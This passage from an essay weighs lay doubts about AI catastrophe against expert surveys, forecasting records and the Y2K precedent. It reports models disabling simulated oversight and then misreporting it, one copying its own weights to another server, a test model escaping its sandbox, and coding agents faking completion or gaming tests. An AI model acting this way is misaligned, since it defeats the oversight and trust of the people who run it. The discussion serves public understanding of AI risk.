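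Both workers know about their own employers' conduct, such as what the managers promised, whether they kept anyone on to check the output, and what happened to pay. They don't know these things about the firm that made the model. What they know may also be partial. Collins and Evans say of planning disputes that people living near a proposed quarry know exactly what harm it will do there but may know little about its benefits elsewhere. Neither worker has any special knowledge of systems that don't exist yet.

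The second doubter, a programmer, says, "I use these agents eight hours a day. They're impressive, and they're not about to kill anybody." Of the three, the programmer knows most about present systems. Programmers see agents misread instructions, report unfinished jobs as finished, and get round failing tests instead of fixing the fault. They also interrupt agents many times a day, and the agents stop. Collins and Evans recognise this sort of expertise in users of cars and computers, and note that manufacturers consult their most advanced customers.

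But a programmer's expertise is in using the product. They may never have trained a model, and may know no more than the translator about why models behave as they do. Their friends probably won't notice the difference between using a model well and understanding it. Collins and Evans argue that scientists speaking outside their specialism have no more authority than other citizens. They also observe that certainty is often greatest just outside the small group doing the research, among people who see simplified results but not the arguments behind them. That should worry programmers who are sure there is no danger as much as those who are sure we are doomed.

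The programmer's remark "I've never seen one resist being stopped" is therefore good evidence about how this product has behaved on these tasks in the past few months. But ordinary work seldom puts an agent in the situations the warnings describe, and it never involves the much more capable systems they are mostly about. The programmer can also compare each release with its announcement and will notice if a model gets worse without explanation. This gives them a sound basis for judging the company's marketing, but little evidence about whether it would hold back a model it thought dangerous.

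The programmer does have one advantage in judging forecasts. In Goldman's account, whether only experts can check a statement depends on the position of the person checking it. If somebody predicted that AI agents would complete a week's programming unaided by a given date, a programmer could tell whether it had happened well before newspaper readers could. A programmer who recorded which forecasts came true, from sceptics as well as enthusiasts, would help everyone else see who understands progress in AI. But the same forecasters may be worse at predicting how such systems would behave if they became powerful enough to escape control.

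The third doubter reads the newspapers and remembers failed predictions about technology: "They promised us robot butlers and the paperless office. I'll believe it when I see it." This doubter neither has nor claims special knowledge of AI systems, but is using discrimination. Collins and Evans, like Goldman, count past unreliability as a legitimate reason to trust someone less.

This is a rough use of the method, however. Goldman's test applies to a particular expert's answers, both right and wrong. The reader is relying on the record of many inventors, salesmen and journalists, few of whom are issuing the present warnings, and probably remembers their failed predictions better than the ones that came true, such as video calls. A general memory of hype also lacks the details needed to judge how much AI's own record of predictions supports the doubt.

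The reader may know more about company conduct than either of the others. Someone who has followed the large technology firms for twenty years has seen what they said when their products hurt people, and whether they later admitted the harm. This resembles the farmers' knowledge of Sellafield, but only if the firms developing AI are the ones they followed. Some of the leading AI developers are too young to have a long record. A habit of disbelieving companies also applies to their reassurances as well as their warnings.

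The reader has a general impression about future systems, which is that new technologies arrive later than their promoters say. If that impression holds up after a fair count of the successes, it is a reasonable basis for adding some years to any forecast. It is a much weaker basis for thinking the technology will never arrive, which the reader would have to believe to dismiss the warning altogether.

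## Is there an expert consensus to measure the doubts against?

Researchers can fairly count a doubt about AI catastrophe as an error only where specialists agree. Several teams have asked specialists about the risk, and the two best-known results seem to conflict. One team found that only 3% of AI researchers name existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) as their main worry about AI. Another found that half of AI researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more.

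### What worries AI researchers most

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online preprint repository since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 replies. 3,718 people typed an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

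One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted a list of categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. The team then sorted every answer by hand, giving each up to three codes. No single worry dominated. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) was less common than hype (5.1%).

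The 3.4% depends on where the coders drew the boundaries between categories. They counted alignment and control (whether AI does what people want) separately, at 4.0%, and disempowerment at 1.0%. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" was therefore not counted as existential risk, although a permanent loss of control is one form of AI catastrophe. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Even with all three codes combined, at most 8.4% of researchers named something like AI catastrophe, and that total includes some answers about control that concerned ordinary decisions made with unreliable systems.

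Worry also varied with how far researchers expected the technology to go. About half (51%) thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the rest.

O'Donovan and colleagues also gave researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey of the British public, and both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. For fourth place, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose less social contact. A doubter who says that AI will spread disinformation and help criminals long before it threatens humanity therefore has much the same priorities as most of these researchers.

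The groups disagreed far more about benefits. Of the British public, 36% did not believe that AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. Such a difference may partly reflect values. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge possible developments in AI. In their overall judgments, the public gave risks half as much weight as benefits, and the experts gave them a third as much. Weighing risks more heavily is not a factual mistake, so a team that built the experts' weights into its model would count differences in values as errors.

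### Where the 5% comes from

The other result comes from AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using one of three versions of the question, assigned at random.

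| What the respondent estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The medians are also inconsistent, since the median probability of extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, which includes loss of control. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should not differ so much unless the wording affected their answers.

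Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the graduates had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. They also point out that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. The 5% is therefore poor evidence of the size of the risk, though it is good evidence of how researchers answer this question.

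Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents must assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, and he thinks almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

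This fairly describes one question, which asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run and had a median of 5% for "extremely bad". But the three questions in the table don't make that assumption, and their medians are the same or higher, so the assumption can't explain the headline. Dietterich's other complaint is stronger. He thinks few respondents did a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, similarly objects that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction.

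### How both results can be true

O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name one worry, while Grace and colleagues asked for a probability. People can think an AI catastrophe is possible without naming it as their first worry. A researcher might be almost sure that AI will flood elections with false stories, and also see a one in twenty chance that it eventually ends humanity. Asked for a single worry, that researcher may well name the false stories, which are nearer and far more likely.

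The survey by Grace and colleagues that produced the 5% figure also shows this pattern. They asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. Misinformation also ranked near the top in the UCL survey.

The results are still in tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, more than any plausible toll from fake news. We might expect people who took the number literally to name extinction more often than 3% of the time. Some respondents probably think the danger is too distant to worry about, or feel they can do nothing about it. Others may not really believe a figure they produced in a few seconds.

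When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for AI Impacts in 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But 70% of respondents also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The typical researcher seems to have thought that the danger deserved more work and that much of the fear came from misunderstanding.

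Both surveys are also old for this subject. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimates of the probability of extinction did not change in that year, so we cannot safely assume that they have risen since or that they have not.

### What expert panels have agreed on

Members of a panel can hear each other's reasons, which survey respondents can't. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT AI Risk project, used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the others' ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk, rating the likelihood of harm only for those they had expertise in. The panel included staff of the British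 and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, professors, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. This is close to the mixed panel that practitioners of gap analysis recommend.

The main result appears to strongly support the warnings. The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies take no extra precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the estimate was 9% even with sensible precautions.

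In the MIT ratings, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one in every 8,000 people, and a cyberattack on banks could cost $100 billion without killing anybody. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Doubting that AI will kill a large share of humanity by 2030 therefore does not contradict the MIT ratings.

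The panel also did not agree on what to fear most. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists. Saeri and colleagues describe the pattern as "dispersion rather than consensus".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, addresses AI catastrophe more directly. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Expert opinion on the likelihood of this "varies greatly", according to the report. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others consider such outcomes implausible, because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

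For AI to escape control in this way, it would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Specialists differ over how likely each of these is. In a gap analysis, they could probably still draw the same boxes and arrows, but they could not agree on how probable it is that the chain runs to the end. A coder could fairly record a gap if an interviewee never considered what access people give to AI systems, but thinking the whole chain improbable wouldn't be fair grounds for recording a misconception.

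Some of the evidence is no longer in dispute. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another test, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, also concludes that current systems could not operate on their own for long enough to escape control. That may not stay true for long, because the same chapter records that the length of task AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months.

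Two statements of research priorities, written by scientists from several countries, suggest how expert agreement is changing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeated an earlier finding that experts broadly agreed AI then lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, but did not agree about the next several years. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited evidence that systems were already using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It proposed tracking early signs such as resistance to shutdown and self-replication. It also counted cases in which people gradually hand over control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats separately. Someone who thinks a machine revolt is absurd but expects society to drift into dependence on AI would therefore be a doubter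 by the report's definition and a worrier by that of the 2026 consensus.

### Whose opinion should count

People concerned about AI catastrophe reply to the sceptical researchers in these surveys that skill in machine learning is not expertise in this risk. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, as saying that a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. The distinction is sound, because someone may know a great deal about making image recognition faster and never have thought about how an institution loses control of a system it depends on.

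But this reply also prevents campaigners from citing the AI Impacts median as expert opinion. If machine learning researchers are not experts on this risk when they dismiss it, they are not experts when they put it at 5% either. Campaigners can still cite the survey to refute the common assumption, noted in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that nobody who works in AI is worried. A doubter who says "no serious scientist believes this" is mistaken about the scientists, even if the doubter is right about AI.

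Their other reply is that disagreement about a probability is not evidence of safety. Suppose five engineers say a bridge has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing today, and five others say one in five. A driver with no reason to prefer either group should put the chance at about 10% and take another road. Doubters can answer that engineers have inspected many bridges and seen some fall, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. They can also answer that disagreement alone can't be enough, or a few determined dissenters could justify any fear, including the fear that a vaccine causes autism. Both answers have some force, but half of 2,778 AI researchers is too many to be a fringe. Their disagreement is a good reason not to be sure that the chance is near zero, though it doesn't show what the chance is.

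Doubters object that specialists in the risk are self-selected, since few people spend a career trying to prevent something they consider impossible. In a group of 1,000 computer science students, 100 might be worried about AI catastrophe. If a fifth of the worried students go into AI safety and only 1% of the others do, the field gains 20 people who were already worried and 9 who were not. About 70% of its specialists would then be worried before they had done any research. Their opinions would mostly reflect who chose to join, so Goldman's argument about independence implies that agreement among a large number of them would add little evidence.

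Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in that survey. Kestin and Soares think the difference probably reflects who chose to attend, along with changes to the wording and the two years between the surveys.

Selection does not prove the safety specialists wrong. People who become heart surgeons also tend to think heart disease matters. Selection filters the opinions of ordinary machine learning researchers too, but in the other direction, since someone who expects AI to kill everybody is less likely to take a job building it. A doubter who discounts the safety specialists for this reason should discount the other researchers a little as well.

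Selection can also affect who answers a survey. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the conferences devoted to AI ethics, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts has good answers to some of these concerns. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, it paid participants, and 15% of those invited took part. The comparable figure for UCL is 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the team analysed replies from about 4% of those invited.

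AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and their median was 5% as well, so keen campaigners can't have produced the headline figure. But this result also makes the figure weaker evidence of expert opinion, because people who have hardly thought about a question are guessing. Specialists who have thought hard about AI catastrophe, meanwhile, may be self-selected. No group of specialists is free of both problems, so a team drawing up an expert model has to assess the evidence for each claim separately.

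### Settled, contested and speculative claims

A claim is settled if specialists on both sides of the argument about catastrophe accept it and observations support it. It is contested if informed specialists disagree about it and current evidence is relevant but not decisive. It is speculative if it concerns systems or events that nobody has observed, so even specialists can only guess.

| Claim | Class | Grounds |
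|---|---|---|
| AI models have disabled oversight and misreported it in tests | Settled | Researchers have observed it; the dispute is about what it implies |
| A system can pursue a goal its makers did not intend without being conscious | Settled | A program trained to collect a coin kept going to the coin's old position after researchers moved it |
| People will be able to detect and stop a highly capable system that misbehaves | Contested | Some specialists rely on monitoring; others expect systems to evade it |
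| Some advanced systems will try to gain power | Contested | Grace and colleagues found no consensus, and a median answer of "unlikely" for 2043 |
| The chance of extinction from AI is 5%, or any other exact figure | Speculative | Estimates change with the wording of the question |
| An AI system that took control would kill people, not just rule them | Speculative | Nobody has observed such a system, and the surveys put both outcomes in one question |

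A doubt can be called a misconception without further argument only if it contradicts a settled claim. "It has no feelings, so it can't be dangerous" does, because its conclusion depends on denying that a mindless program can pursue the wrong goal. "They'd just pull the plug" contradicts one side of a contested claim, so a team that wants to record it as an error has to give its reasons and show them to someone who disagrees.

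Someone who says AI won't wipe us out is contradicting only a forecast. The team can ask why they are so sure, and it should ask the same of someone who is sure that AI will.

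## What past hype, failed predictions and everyday use show

Many people who are sure that AI won't kill everybody say they have heard such claims before. This is the track-record argument, that a warning is probably false because earlier warnings or promises of its kind were false. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, and the Cumbrian farmers reasoned the same way after the three-week forecast failed.

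### "Most of their predictions have been wrong"

In the autumn of 2026, newspapers and magazines repeatedly carried the argument that the AI industry's failed predictions are a reason to doubt its warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that both men are sincere but writes that Hubinger's figure "seems plucked out of thin air". Ball groups such warnings with the industry's promises, including a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. According to the article's standfirst, nobody should treat the industry's staff as sages, because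 "most of their predictions have been wrong".

Others stress how old the warnings are. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces them to Stephen Hawking and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) goes back about as far. Robbins's *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (2026) goes back to 1014, when Archbishop Wulfstan of York told the English, who were losing to the Vikings, that the world was nearing its end.

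People who doubt predictions about AI can point to past failures. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened on time. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Steve Lohr's 2025 article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

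The radiology forecast is the most useful of these to a doubter because Hinton, who made it, is now among the best-known people warning of extinction. He made a confident, checkable prediction about AI and got it wrong, which is the kind of track record Goldman had in mind.

The error in all these cases was the date. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, years after Musk said they would. These delays are a reason to expect more delays, but a warning that AI may kill everyone some day would still be right if it happened in 2050 instead of 2030.

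It is also not clear that most predictions about AI have been wrong. People remember the ridiculous ones, and few publications keep count. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so about half were right and a third were plainly wrong. However, its editors chose and graded the predictions themselves, and predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting twenty.

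### Forecasters who expected too little

Some people also expected too little of AI, but their forecasts are harder to recall because cautious predictions are rarely mocked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI advances that later happened.

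| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

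Both groups were too sceptical, and the superforecasters were more so. The four misses are probably weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because the same advance in language models caused all of them, so together they count for little more than one.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the rule that new technology arrives later than people say held for hydrogen but not for AI over the same few years.

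The institute found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, even though the superforecasters, who as a group had underestimated AI more, had also given a far lower chance of extinction from AI by 2100 (a median of 0.38%, against 3% among the specialists). Across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Being right about next year's test scores doesn't seem to show who is right about extinction, which makes it hard for either side to settle the matter by track record.

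Since then, AI has mostly continued to improve faster than people expected. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how models generally reach near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that a standing forecasting panel surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier.

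METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

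Sceptics can fairly question any single time-horizon figure, but the trend is much firmer. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible systematic error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

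The tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies can train models intensively on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures but warned that it may be less general than the headline numbers suggest. METR also tried some tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

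*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sceptical case with AI companies' internal data. Naam estimated the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time if METR's trend carried over to everyday research work. The estimate was 33 times the length found in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length found in Google's. If this is right, doubters who say that tests make AI look better than it is have a point that many specialists had missed.

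### How the dated scenarios have fared

Warnings of AI catastrophe seldom include dates. An important exception is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers during 2027. In the worse of its two endings, AI kills nearly everybody in 2030. The project has since publicly graded its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

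| What the scenario described | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| About $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| AI agents that impress in demonstrations but often bungle tasks | Broadly right |
| A leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | A lead of two months at most |
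| China merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

The project estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, and at 70–90% by August 2026. It also misjudged how much attention the public would pay, which it called its biggest predictive error, though it suspects it had picked a bad measure. Self-assessments can be lenient, but others have reached similar views. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the project's models before publication and thought the scenario "farfetched". A year later it described many of the specific predictions as "scarily close to our reality".

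The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened in 2026. In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably replace even the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The forecast changed mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. On that measure the world was five months ahead of the scenario. In August even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

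Lifland and colleagues pushed their predicted date back and then brought it forward. People who only wanted to protect a belief from refutation would have pushed it back each time, so the moving date is a weak reason for doubt. Doubters have a stronger complaint that outsiders can't check the evidence behind the latest change, because Anthropic made METR redact much of the report. Naam calls this irresponsible. Naam also relies on data from OpenAI and Google, while Lifland and colleagues rely on Anthropic's, so both could be right if Anthropic is far ahead. Readers can't find out until Anthropic publishes more.

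Other predictions with specific dates have also had mixed results. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* checks the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, an extract of which Field gave to survey respondents. It found that some forecasts were wrong, that AI revenue was behind schedule, and that it was still unclear whether AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal by its own measurements. Its next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

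So far these tests have covered how fast AI improves, how much money it makes and who leads. They haven't covered the later parts of the scenarios, where a very capable system turns on people and people can't stop it. Progress since 2022 has weakened the argument that AI won't get that good that fast, but it doesn't affect the doubts of someone who accepts all that progress and still doesn't believe AI would kill people.

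### Counting false alarms

How much should a run of false alarms lower our confidence in the next one? A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough answer. Suppose that we start with no idea what share of alarms are true, so that any share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. If *s* of the first *n* alarms turn out to be true, the chance that the next is true is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

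This amounts to adding two imaginary alarms to the record, one true and one false. If every alarm so far has been false, *s* is zero and the chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 10% after 8 false alarms and 2% after 48. The chance falls with each false alarm but never reaches zero, which seems sensible.

It is hard to know which alarms to count. The numbers below illustrate how much the choice matters. They are invented, except in the rows for 8 and 48.

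| Alarms on the record | False | True | Chance that the next is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of AI catastrophe whose date has passed, if there are none | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Eight warnings, all false | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| Forty-eight warnings, all false | 48 | 0 | 2% |
| Every end-of-the-world prediction since Wulfstan | 498 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Warnings about dangerous products and technologies | 40 | 8 | 18% |

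The 50% in the first row is not a credible estimate, because the rule produces a number even when there is no record at all. The last row allows for warnings that were correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. A doubter will naturally choose the end-of-the-world row and a worrier the row that includes asbestos. The rule can't determine which choice is right, because it assumes that all the alarms are of one kind.

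Archbishop Wulfstan's sermon seems a bad comparison because he based his warning on the sins of the English and the nearness of the Last Judgement, and the failure of those reasons is no evidence about machines. Hinton's radiology forecast is a better comparison because he and his field are now giving the warning about AI, though the forecast was about usefulness and the warning is about control. Old alarms about AI raise another problem. If somebody warned in 1984 that computers would soon destroy humanity, the quiet years that followed mostly confirm that the computers of the time were too weak to do it. The rule assumes the chance of catastrophe is fixed, but the dispute is about whether it is rising.

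An incident from 2026 shows how hard it can be to mark an alarm true or false. OpenAI was testing a model in what should have been a sealed environment, and the model found a way out to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet by mistake. Someone who had predicted that a model would get out of its test environment was right, but not if they had also predicted that nobody could stop it, since by Ball's account its operators could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention.

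Even if the doubter has counted fairly and reached 2%, the warning may still justify a precaution. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of the loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds the precaution's cost. At 2%, the loss has to be more than 50 times the cost, or 100 times if the precaution works only half the time. Most people pay for house insurance against losses much less likely than that. Small chances also add up. The rule that gives 2% after 48 false alarms gives a chance of 10/59, or about 17%, that at least one of the next ten alarms is true.

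Doubters can reasonably reply that precautions against AI catastrophe could be very expensive. If a long pause in development delayed cures for common diseases, people would also die as a result, and the 50-to-1 comparison would have to include the harm done by precautions. But this is an argument about what to do, and it doesn't rely on the claim that "they're always wrong".

### The alarms nobody survives to count

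If an extinction warning had come true, nobody would be here to record it. People who look back will therefore always find that every such warning was false, however dangerous the world had been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

If 1,000 planets each receive 48 extinction warnings, and each warning has a 10% chance of being true, about 6 planets survive them all (1,000 × 0.9^48). If each warning has only a 0.1% chance of being true, about 953 survive. The survivors in both cases have the same record of 48 false alarms, even though those in the first case needed far more luck.

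The record may still be evidence of safety. A survivor who could have been on any of the 2,000 planets might reason that the safe group has 953 survivors for every 6 in the dangerous one, so they are more than 150 times as likely to be in the safe group. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence can be evidence in this way. If it can, a long run of survival still counts in favour of safety. If it can't, the run is no evidence about the risk of total extinction.

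Whichever is right, much of the track-record argument still holds. If AI had killed a third of humanity, or taken control and left people alive, there would be witnesses, so the absence of such events from history is ordinary evidence. Failed predictions about AI's abilities, such as when robotaxis would arrive, are ordinary evidence too, because their failure doesn't affect whether anyone is alive to observe it. The puzzle also matters less for AI than it seems to, because the last century's computers couldn't have killed everybody, so people didn't need luck to survive them.

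### When nothing happens because people fixed it

For many people, the millennium bug, or Y2K, is the standard example of a false alarm. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900, and in the late 1990s experts warned that power, banking and transport could fail. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by the usual estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

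We should expect a quiet New Year in 2000 whether the Y2K danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked. Suppose the chance of a quiet New Year was 90% if the danger was real and the repairs were thorough, and 99% if the danger was exaggerated. The quiet would then be only 1.1 times as likely if the danger was exaggerated, so it is very weak evidence of exaggeration.

Italy and South Korea did much less to repair the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain, yet all four had little trouble. The economist John Quiggin later used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending had been wasted. Those who defend the repairs reply that the late starters depended less on old software and could use fixes that others had already paid for. The bug was real, and in Sheffield it caused a hospital computer to give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.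 The warnings were probably right about the fault but overestimated how much would fail at once.

The Y2K defence, that a predicted disaster didn't happen because people prevented it, works only if someone can say what was fixed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the full version that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups soon built more powerful programs. Nobody had fixed anything in the meantime, so this looks like a false alarm about GPT-2, even though machine-written spam and fake articles did spread later.

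People who warn of AI catastrophe rarely claim to have already prevented one. They mostly say that the dangerous systems don't exist yet. So they can't explain the lack of a catastrophe so far by comparing it to Y2K, where preparation may have prevented serious failures. They may make that comparison later if governments impose a slowdown and nothing terrible follows. The two sides will then be arguing, as people did about Y2K, over whether the precautions worked or were never needed.

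### What false alarms do to people who hear them

Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, and they have unusually good data on this. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in places with different rates of recent false alarms. They estimated that where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), a similar tornado would cause 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. That fits the idea that people stop taking shelter after repeated false alarms.

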